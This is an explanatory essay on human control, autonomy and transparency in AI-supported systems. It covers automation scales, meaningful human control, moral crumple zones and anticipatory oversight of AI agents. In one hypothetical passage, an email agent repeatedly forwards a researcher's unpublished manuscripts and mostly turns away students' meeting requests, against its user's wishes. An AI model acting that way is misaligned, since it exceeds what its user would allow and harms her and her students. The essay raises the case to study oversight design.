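# Control, autonomy and transparency in AI-supported systems: how much oversight and explanation people need

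## What control, autonomy and transparency mean

Software now advises, decides and acts for people in offices, hospitals, cars and homes, and arguments about how it should do so often involve control, autonomy and transparency. Control concerns who can direct, correct or stop a system. Autonomy concerns people's ability to run their own lives, though engineers also use the word for machines that run without supervision. Transparency concerns who can understand a system and its results. Laws, technical standards and company policies often call for all three together, but improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

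In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a public office for housing benefit. The office's software compares her declared income with her bank records and finds a deposit of 900 euros. The deposit was her brother repaying a loan, but the software classes it as undeclared earnings and recommends refusing the claim. A caseworker sees the recommendation and can accept or overrule it.

The caseworker is the software's user because he works with it. He is probably also its overseer, since the office expects him to watch for mistakes and step in before they do harm, which is called human oversight. For that he needs the power to overrule the recommendation without being penalised for it. If a refusal takes one click and an override takes a written memo, he will not override much. He also needs to see which deposit triggered the recommendation. He can learn almost nothing from a risk score of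 0.83, but if he knows the deposit's date and amount, he can phone and ask about it.

The claimant is an affected person, meaning someone a system makes or advises on decisions about. She doesn't use the software herself, so a control panel wouldn't help her. She needs a way to correct the record and to reach someone who can reverse the decision. She also needs to know that software was involved and why it recommended refusal, explained clearly enough for her to respond.

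The office is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It chooses which claims go through the software, how many minutes a caseworker gets for each file, and whether to keep the product. It needs information about thousands of claims at once, such as how many refusals are overturned on appeal and whether some groups of people are refused more often than others. The supplier, or provider, can alter the model itself, which the office cannot do. For that it needs technical detail and reports of errors that occur in use, but not the claimant's name. Andrada, Clowes and Smart similarly argue in *Varieties of Transparency* that developers, deployers, users and policymakers may each need different information, even when they are all judging whether the same system deserves trust.

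### Control and the two kinds of autonomy

Control is the power to direct, correct or stop what a system does, either while it is working or through limits set beforehand. For example, if an office rules that its software may never recommend refusal because of a deposit below 1,000 euros, it exercises control over every later case, even when nobody is monitoring the software.

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to decide and act by their own reasons and goals. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, treat it as self-determination with several parts: the capacity to govern oneself, other people's duty to respect that capacity and their actual respect for it, self-respect, and the exercise of the capacity in real decisions. Money, law and information are preconditions. On their account, a person who could think for herself but never does so is not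 fully autonomous. That would include a caseworker who has every right to disagree with a system's recommendations but follows them out of habit. They do not count every interference as a violation, since some, such as having to stop at a red light, hardly affect a person's autonomy compared with a restriction on religious freedom.

System independence, which engineers also call autonomy, is how much a system does without human input. Laitinen and Sahlgren call it "functional autonomy" and attribute it to bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners, none of which can judge whether their goals are worth having. Battaglia (2026) also finds that human and machine autonomy share little beyond the name, in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, a chapter written mainly with weapons in mind. Autonomy in people is a condition of being morally responsible, while in machines it is an operating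 capacity.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, covers the conflict between autonomy and control in a separate test dimension. The developer first grades how far an application can limit what people perceive or do. A program that identifies bird calls gets a low grade, a personalised news stream a medium one, and a program that helps to decide university admissions without the applicants' knowledge a high one. If the grade is medium or high, the developer must justify the division of work between people and software, and describe what would happen if the software were switched off. This description can reveal a problem that checking for an off switch would miss. An organisation can come to depend on an application so heavily that it can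 no longer realistically shut it down, and according to the catalogue, human supervision is then void. For example, a benefits office that has let its experienced assessors go might be unable to work without the software.

Feeling in control is different from having control. Laitinen and Sahlgren set aside the sense of autonomy because it can be mistaken, and the same is true of the sense of control. A caseworker who confirms two hundred recommendations a day may feel in charge, although at two minutes a file he has no chance of discovering the brother's loan. People can also have more control than they realize, as when a claimant thinks a refusal is final but has a right of appeal that would overturn it. Disempowerment, the loss of a person's real ability to judge, choose or act, can therefore happen without any feeling of loss, and a survey that asks users whether they feel in control will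 not detect it. Even a good measure may mislead if it covers only one part of a person's life. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, which examines a video recommender, distinguishes six spheres in which technology affects people's lives, because its effects on autonomy in one sphere can contradict its effects in another. It also warns that people often mistake algorithms that represent somebody else's interests for impartial extensions of themselves.

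### Scales of system independence

Attempts to grade system independence go back to remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels, which in their best-known wording run roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
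3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. It decides and does everything, and takes no account of the person.

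The benefits software is at level 4, or at level 5 if the caseworker's click sends the letter. If the office changed one rule so that refusals went out unless somebody objected within two days, the software would move to level 6 with the same model and error rate. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system reports to the person, so the scale partly measures transparency as well as independence. A system can therefore move up the scale by reporting less, without taking over any more of the work.

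A single number also doesn't show which parts of the work the system does independently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the benefits office, the software gathers and analyses information almost alone, suggests a decision and leaves the acting to the caseworker. Because he comes in only at the end, he could use his own judgement freely and still base his decision on another person's bank records if the software had fetched the wrong ones at the start.

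Both schemes predate AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions on their own, such as sending messages or running programs. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user. They follow one request through all five levels, keeping the agent's model, tools and environment the same. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

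| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request, completes lines of code | Plans and runs the whole job; no suggested action goes ahead without approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, reads and summarises the literature | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, takes over the agent's work at any time |
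| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asks which topics to pursue | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes; may have no means of taking over |
| 4. Approver | Shows its plan for information only, asks for passwords and for a yes or no on the report's format | Supplies what is missing, approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Reads the activity logs; can shut everything down |

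Because the agent's abilities stay the same from row to row, Feng and colleagues conclude that its level of autonomy is a design decision and not just a result of its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day with nobody checking. The level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks for confirmation. An approver can still refuse, but somebody or something else has framed the choice, and Feng and colleagues worry that approval will become rubber-stamping. They think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. The caseworker's position looks much like an approver's, but decisions that affect a family's rent are not low-stakes.

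The proposed test fits the definition less well. It first runs the agent without human help, then adds help in stages until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help at that point determines the level. An unreliable agent would score low on this test even if its owner let it run unsupervised. The test seems to measure how much supervision an agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets.

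Others have nonetheless adopted the five roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, uses them unchanged and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. The same term can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. On a scale of the agent's role, the "consultant" is software that does substantive work only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the person.

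A more basic dispute is whether any one-dimensional scale of automation can be right. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such scales allow more automation only by reducing human control. He puts the two on separate axes and recommends high levels of both. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still frames the picture, sees the result at once and can override any setting. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, uses the same two axes to sort failures into over-automation, where people have too little control, and over-control, where they do by hand what a machine should do. Poretschkin and colleagues take the older view that a highly independent application restricts its users' freedom to act. Much of this disagreement seems to depend on what counts as control.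 A highly automated system can still have preset limits, good displays and a working override, but it cannot leave a person to decide each of ten thousand claims.

### In, on and over the loop

Regulators and engineers often use shorter terms based on "the loop", the cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system completes nothing until a person confirms it. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself in normal conditions while a person supervises and intervenes when something goes wrong. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Some writers use it as a synonym for "on the loop". Others, more usefully, use it for a person who sets the goals and limits, reviews results in bulk and can change the rules or halt the system, but does not follow individual cases. The manager of the benefits office would be over the loop in this second sense.

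Poretschkin and colleagues use four levels, which run from "human control" through "in the loop" and "on the loop" to "out of the loop". Under human control, the application only assists and people make every decision. Out of the loop, people only choose whether to use the application and perhaps give it a destination. Robot vacuum cleaners and high-frequency trading are out of the loop. Automated credit decisions are on the loop if a person can override them afterwards, and otherwise out of the loop.

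The benefits software would fall under "human control", the most reassuring of the four labels, because the caseworker signs every decision. But the label describes what he is allowed to do, and Battaglia points out that being in the loop does not mean a person is guiding the system. She draws on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well as causal influence, and whose two tests for meaningful control are called tracking and tracing. The catalogue contains a related warning about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. If users overrate an application, they supervise it less, and it then runs more independently than its designers intended. A system can therefore move from one level to the next without any change to its software or paperwork.

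### Kinds of transparency

Transparency is the degree to which a given person can understand how a system works and why it produced a result. The same program can therefore be transparent to its engineers but not to the claimant. An explanation is a statement given to a particular person about why a system produced a particular result or how it generally behaves. It is one means of transparency, along with documentation, logs and training.

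When officials call for transparency, they usually want to see into a system. The European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven key requirements in 2019, but Andrada and colleagues complain that it didn't define the term. They call this kind of transparency reflective and divide it by what there is to see. Information transparency covers the algorithms, the training data and anything else a person needs to judge whether a system is fair or safe. Material transparency covers hardware, energy, mining and labour. Transformational transparency covers how a system changes the people who use it. For example, long reliance on satellite navigation changes a driver's ability to find the way unaided. This last kind is easily overlooked, but it may matter most for the benefits office in the long run, because no disclosure about the model would show that caseworkers could no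 longer assess a claim themselves.

Understanding why a model produced a particular result is different from having access to its inner workings. The claimant can learn that her claim failed because of a 900-euro deposit without knowing anything else about the model. An engineer with access to every number in the model may still be unable to explain that result. Andrada and colleagues note that even the designers of a neural network may be unsure how it produces particular outputs. The Fraunhofer catalogue reflects this difference by assessing transparency for users and affected persons separately from transparency for experts. It has a further heading for whether the records would support an audit.

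Philosophers of technology use "transparency" in nearly the opposite sense. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, starts from Heidegger's carpenter, who attends to the hammering without consciously thinking about the hammer, and Merleau-Ponty's blind person, who feels the pavement through the cane rather than the cane itself. Such tools are transparent because a skilled user looks through them to the task. Andrada and colleagues call this transparency-in-use. Wheeler shows that either this or the ordinary kind of transparency can exist without the other. A technician may understand a device that constantly demands its user's attention, and an expert may work fluently with a device whose inner workings she doesn't understand.

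Interface designers often aim for transparency-in-use, but Wheeler thinks they should hesitate to do so with AI. He describes a real supermarket trolley whose handle display sorted products into three health categories and changed what shoppers bought. He then imagines a version that has learned its categories by training. Such systems sometimes classify things in ways no person would. If the display were a simple colour code, the shopper would follow it without reflection, and the odd classifications would steer her purchases without her noticing. This thought experiment shows that the problem could occur, but not how often it does. Similarly, after some months the caseworker in the benefits office may no longer see a recommendation he could doubt, only a claim that fails.

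### How the concepts come apart

A caseworker who gets a score without reasons has control but doesn't understand the recommendations. He can overrule any of them, but he has no way to tell which ones he should, so he will either guess or stop overruling them.

People can understand what a system is doing without being able to control it. At level 5 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the user is an observer. She can see in the logs that the agent has chosen a poor dataset, but she cannot tell it to choose another. She can only switch the agent off, which ends all its work, good and bad. A claimant who receives a clear and accurate letter of refusal but has no route of appeal has even less control.

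A person can have both an explanation and the power to override a system, yet lack the skill to use them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automating industrial plants may worsen the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. Operators usually remain responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job and the part they practise least while watching a display on quiet shifts. Similarly, a new caseworker might have a full list of reasons and an override button on the screen, but if he has never worked through a claim by hand, he may not know that a repaid loan is not income.

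Personal autonomy does not simply increase or decrease with control and transparency. Someone who lets an AI agent pay her bills gives up control over each payment, but may live more by her own goals as a result, provided that she chose the arrangement and can end it. A person can also perform each action herself and still be steered, like Wheeler's shopper, who takes every item off the shelf herself.

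People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what to do in the benefits office. Some want the caseworker to decide every claim himself, while others want the office to set firm limits and let the software decide the straightforward cases, which would get most families their money sooner. They also disagree about whether the office owes the woman it refused an explanation of how the software reached its recommendation, or a system with a low error rate and a quick appeal to someone with the authority to pay her. They disagree just as much about who should make these choices. In this case the supplier designed the screen and a manager set the limit of two minutes per file, and neither asked the caseworker or the claimant. Some people would leave such choices to the supplier and the manager, and others would give them to lawmakers, the caseworkers' profession or the people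 who live with the decisions.

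## The view that a person should keep the final say

People can want a caseworker to decide every claim while accepting that software makes fewer mistakes. They object to letting software refuse a family help with rent because someone has to be answerable for the refusal. *Humans and Machines* (2023), an opinion from the German Ethics Council, states this position in full. The council is an independent body that advises Germany's government and parliament on ethical questions.

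The council divides responsibility into five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before what authority, for what, and under what norm. In the benefits office, the caseworker is responsible to the claimant, before an appeals tribunal, for the refusal, under the law on housing benefit. Little of this would make sense if the software took his place, because a tribunal cannot discipline a program, which has no job, money or reputation to lose. The council's own argument is that only purposive, intentional and controlled behaviour counts as action, that machines have no intentions, and that only human beings can therefore bear moral responsibility. Some philosophers would dispute the premise about machines, because they define a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of. Even if they are right, a claimant gains very little from holding a program to account.

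A person can also weigh a case that nobody foresaw. Whoever wrote the rule about undeclared earnings may never have considered loans between brothers, but a caseworker who hears about this one can see that it isn't income. *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the Deutscher Ethikrat's German leaflet on its opinion, makes the related point about statistics that group characteristics never fully capture an individual, so judging single cases remains important. The argument about unforeseen cases has weakened faster than the one about answerability, because a current language model might well spot the word "loan" on a bank statement and ask about it.

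If the family loses its flat because of a wrong refusal, the claimant is due a sincere apology from the person who wronged her as well as the missing payments. Software can print the words, but the council holds that a program that simulates sympathy is still not a person one can deal with. An apology from a caseworker who never had a chance to notice the mistake wouldn't mean much either.

The office's director could arguably answer and apologise for all its decisions, and the council itself accepts that institutions can be responsible too. But the director never looked at this claim. She can defend the choice of software and its error rate, while the woman wants to know why she in particular cannot pay her rent. People who want a person to keep the final say give that difference a lot of weight, more than people who would rather set limits in advance do.

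### Whether delegation extends or diminishes authorship

The council judges whether to hand a task to a machine by whether doing so expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's capacity to originate their own actions. If the software adds up the bank statements and the caseworker spends the saved hour talking to claimants, his authorship grows. If he spends the day confirming the software's recommendations, it shrinks. If the letters go out without his involvement, the software has replaced him, which the council treats as a separate outcome.

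The same change can help one person and harm another, so the council asks whose authorship is affected. It gives the example of social services, where people can become the objects of a system's "decisions". It also warns that authorship can shrink unintentionally, because automation bias may gradually lead people to treat a system's advice as the decision.

The council wants all relevant patients to have access to a medical AI application if careful studies show that it works better than conventional treatment. But it opposes replacing doctors completely, even where staff are short, and says in the leaflet that AI should support decisions, not replace them. It also doubts that software necessarily improves decisions in public administration.

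The test shows whether a change is a gain or a loss, but not how much loss is too much. Suppose new software left the caseworker with less to decide but got most families their money three weeks earlier. The council would compare the effects on each group in that setting, and reasonable people could disagree about the result.

### Meaningful human control

A stricter standard for human control came from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the term "meaningful human control" to that debate and to the campaign group Article 36, which used it in 2013. Armed forces commonly required only that an operator be "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found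 this too loose because such an operator knows only what the system shows, has little time, and may be swayed by how the screen presents the information. At UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for such control. They started from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone outside needs help fails the first requirement, even if he knows he ought to go. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

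The first condition, tracking, requires a whole system, including the people who operate it, to respond to reasons. Its behaviour must change when the relevant human reasons change, or when the facts that matter to those reasons change. A good record is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the right thing, it would have to classify animals correctly across a wide range of situations it could have encountered but didn't.

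The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink.

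Most of the reasons a self-driving car should track are society's, not the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the car to obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's peculiar reading of them. If the car can't deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane may keep it under control as well as better software would. Tracing is harder to arrange. If the manufacturer expects the driver to take over in an emergency, the driver has to be able and motivated to do so, and know that he is answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this may require new kinds of training and licensing.

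The benefits software does badly on both tracking and tracing. It recommended refusal although the 900 euros were a loan, just as it would have if they had been wages. It tracks deposits, much as the classifier tracked snow. The caseworker, who is also part of the system, could correct this, but only if he has time to phone the claimant. An engineer at the supplier may know that the software cannot recognise a loan but assume that caseworkers will catch such cases. The caseworker knows that he signs the decision but assumes that the software has checked the deposit. Neither meets the tracing condition, which requires the same person to understand the software's limits and to know that he is answerable for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap.

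A decision can pass both tests and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and so would a benefits manager who told the supplier to refuse as many claims as possible. People can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Calvert adds that interpretations of the concept have multiplied while engineers still lack clear instructions for applying it.

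Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, which is a further difficulty for defenders of the final say. In the debate over weapons, Peter Asaro and others held that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda thought that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. So one can accept the theory and still let software decide housing claims within limits set beforehand. To resist that conclusion, defenders have to return to the unforeseen case. If nobody can list in advance all the reasons that matter to a claim, only someone who looks at the claim can make the system respond to them.

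### Passing control back and forth

A person who cannot attend to every case might attend only to those that need her. Robotics engineers call this variable autonomy, and by "autonomy" they mean the system's independence. Control passes between person and machine during use, and the person's share can range from full remote control to none. This suits robots that explore unfamiliar places over an unreliable connection. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) proposes variable autonomy as a way to achieve meaningful human control more generally. Designers must first decide which parts of the work can be handed over, what triggers a handover, and whether only the person can start one or the system can too.

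Their main example is the Apple Card, a credit card for which the bank Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Some women got much lower credit limits than their husbands, sometimes despite better credit scores. When they complained, they were told that an algorithm had decided and that they could not challenge the decision. Apple's staff could not see how the system worked, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and poor handling of appeals. Methnani and colleagues would have named someone beforehand who could inspect a contested decision, explain it and take over if the system was wrong.

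That would have helped those applicants, but it is a diagnosis made afterwards, not a test of the method. Methnani and colleagues also accept part of the opposing view, since they think continuous human oversight of every credit decision isn't feasible. In the benefits office, the software might pay straightforward claims itself and pass doubtful ones to the caseworker, who would then have more time for each. But the software has to flag a claim as doubtful first, and it flagged nothing about the brother's deposit. Even if the caseworker could take over at any time, he would still need some reason to open that file.

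Handing control to a person can also go wrong. Methnani and colleagues warn designers not to assume that the person will respond or can take over at once without disruption. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without them, and the aircraft went into a mode that gives the pilots primary control and removes some of the usual protections. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

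### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that crash to make the most damaging objection to giving a person the final say. She argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control over the system. The operator may then protect the technology in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver, by absorbing the force of a collision.

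The pilots of Flight 447 made a fatal error when they raised the nose instead of lowering it. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, which pilots monitor more than they fly, and neither could feel through his stick what the other was doing. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news headlines focused on the pilots. Elish found the same emphasis after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in a crucial tank.

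The example of pilots is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a person to have the final say, because pilots have long had it. A US regulation makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and directly responsible for it. Elish objects that engineers, managers and regulators now share control over a flight, while the pilot is still held responsible. A rule that the caseworker decides could work the same way. If newspapers reported that a family had been wrongly refused, the office and the supplier could both blame the caseworker because he had signed the decision.

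In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the impact. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

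Elish picked her accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after technicians typed commands too quickly, yet the press blamed the computer. Investigators had had months to find the software error before the public heard of the accidents. In the TU Delft interview *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink summarises more systematic evidence from the university's simulation studies. People held the driver of an automated car responsible for an accident even when they knew that this was unreasonable.

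### An experiment on felt responsibility

Others blamed the people in Elish's cases. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied whether overseers themselves feel responsible when software narrows their options. They analysed data from 274 of the 280 people they recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. After thirty seconds the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and an alarm signalled that the participant was now in charge. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine flights it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience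 at least one crash.

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the AI's developer. The paper is inconsistent about how responsible they held the AI itself. The abstract reports no change, but the results section reports a significant difference between one option and six.

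The single-option group also chose faster and was correct more often. Cutting the options from six to two brought no detectable improvement. In this task, then, the software improved the overseer's decisions only when it narrowed the options to one, and Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight is worth requiring in such a case. Participants could always reject every option, but they did so in fewer than two per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn designers against offering such choices to keep people feeling responsible.

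The final flight in their study suggests that the warning is needed. No available option would have prevented that crash, yet participants with two or more options felt more responsible for it than those with only one. Earlier mistakes may have influenced their answers, because they could crash the drone by choosing badly on the first nine flights and the single-option group could not. But if the effect is real, a second button may be enough to make an overseer feel responsible, even if neither button works. The participants were also novices in a simulation where nobody could get hurt, and their answers show only how responsible they felt, not whether they were responsible.

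### What a real final say would take

Defenders of human control can answer that none of these people had the kind of final say the view calls for. An overseer who lacks the time or information to find the brother's loan can't make the system respond to it, so tracking fails. If he also doesn't know what the software tends to miss, and nobody who does know accepts responsibility, tracing fails as well. Abbink and his colleagues add that a person's responsibility must be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system. The moral crumple zone violates that requirement, so defenders can say it isn't a consequence of their view.

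This is a fair reply, and some people do have the required kind of final say. In robot-assisted surgery, as Calvert describes it, the instruments usually follow the surgeon's hands, and the surgeon can override them at any moment. But a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, while the caseworker handles two hundred claims a day at two minutes each. If he needed fifteen minutes to read a file properly and make a phone call, a day's claims would take fifty hours, and the office would need seven or eight caseworkers instead of one. They would also need good information, practice in assessing claims by hand, and real freedom to overrule the software. Even then they would miss some errors, and experiments would be needed to find out how many.

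An office that can't pay for this could reserve careful review for refusals, since a family that gets its money has little reason to complain. It could also keep the present arrangement, but Abbink would then want it to admit that the system is no longer under meaningful human control and to stop claiming otherwise.

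## The view that people should set limits and let the system act

An office that can't afford seven more caseworkers could instead set limits for its software in advance, let it work within them and check the results afterwards. Some people prefer this arrangement even when an office has plenty of staff. They argue that a person who approves every step hasn't really delegated anything, so people should exercise control mostly before and after the work.

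In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should set limits for AI agents and let the agents act within them. In their example, the head of a research group gives an agent her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents include students, collaborators, journalists and administrators, who require different degrees of confidentiality. The agent handles dozens of items an hour.

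Suppose the system handles 40 messages an hour and its user takes one minute to review each. She would spend 40 minutes of every hour reviewing, or five hours and twenty minutes of an eight-hour day. She would save some typing, but correspondence would still fill most of her day. Ten-second reviews would take less than seven minutes an hour, but ten seconds is hardly enough to read a message, let alone the exchange that led to it. A monthly summary would take even less time, but it would reach her after any harm had happened.

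Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent starts and revises them after seeing what it did. They want this to complement intervention during the work, not replace it.

### Sheridan's five functions

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels of automation, divided the supervision of an automated system into five functions. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the work, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result. The research leader plans and teaches when she tells the agent how to treat her mail. If she watches messages go out and stops one, she is monitoring and intervening. She learns when she reads the week's record and changes her instructions.

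Monitoring suffers most as the agent takes on more work, because the user can watch less of it without giving up the time she hoped to save. People's attention also drifts when they watch a machine for long. Baum and colleagues shift most of her effort to planning, teaching and learning. She still intervenes, but mainly when the agent stops to ask in situations she listed beforehand.

Managers often treat their staff this way, setting goals, leaving people to do the work and judging the results. But a human assistant soon learns from conversation that the group leader would put aside almost anything to help a student in trouble. Baum and colleagues think people can't rely on an AI agent to pick up such things, so the leader has to write them down. A current language model may infer many of them from general information about universities, but it is much less likely to infer that this leader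 keeps drafts more private than her university requires.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Much of what a user has to write down for an AI agent applies to many messages. The philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons by how close they are to an action. A proximal reason applies to one immediate action, as when the agent declines a meeting because the slot is taken. A distal reason is a plan, value or commitment behind many actions, such as the user's commitment to supervising students. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way correctly throughout a journey and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

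Baum and colleagues describe how the correspondence agent could go wrong in the same way. Over a week it declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so the people it turns away are mostly students. In another case the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to someone who asked for it and had a plausible use for it. After it has done this half a dozen times, confidential work is circulating far more widely than its author would allow.

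This seems a better argument against approving each step than the arithmetic. A very fast reader might get through 40 messages an hour, but she could approve every refusal for the same sensible reason the agent had and never notice the pattern. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and the agent would then meet it only for the reasons that matter least to her.

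### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the written terms a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions for handing a matter back. The research leader's first version might read:

- Purposes: Answer routine messages within one working day. Keep Tuesday and Thursday mornings free for writing. If the two conflict, let the messages wait.
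- Limits: You may schedule, move or decline meetings of up to an hour. You may not agree to spend money, comment to the press or send unpublished work to anyone outside the group.
- Considerations: A collaborator's deadline usually matters more than internal paperwork. You can turn down journalists I don't know, but a long-standing collaborator who is writing for a newspaper is still a collaborator.
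- Hand back to me: Any promise that would be hard to withdraw, any complaint or personal difficulty, and any case in which two of these instructions conflict.

The last entry largely determines how much time she saves. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of whether personal agents remember how their users like to work, treats a step as important enough to stop for if it is irreversible, affects other people or spends money. That rule suits an agent that mostly edits its user's own notes and calendar. But nearly every email affects somebody else, and she can rarely take one back, so it could return all 40 messages an hour to her. Under the narrower conditions above, the agent might hand back two an hour, which would take her six minutes at three minutes each.

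Once the research leader has written the agenda, she needs a way to make the agent follow it, because the agenda alone only states what she wants. Baum and colleagues list three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the model respond to the agenda, restrictions built into the agent, and barriers outside it, such as a monitor that stops the work and calls a person. The research leader could, for example, give the agent no access to the folder of unpublished manuscripts.

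On Friday she inspects the record and finds, say, that the agent declined 11 of 14 requests from students but only 5 of 30 from everyone else. She had never written down that students come first because it hadn't occurred to her that she needed to. She now adds a rule that the agent should offer a student the next free half-hour, even on a writing morning, and ask her if there is none within three days. Inspection may also reveal cases the agenda doesn't settle, and it gives other people a chance to object. Baum and colleagues picture the process as a spiral because each round of work starts from a better agenda than the last. Some checks can happen daily, while a new job or funder would call for a broader revision.

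### How users supervise agents in practice

Users of programming agents have moved some way towards this arrangement on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions.

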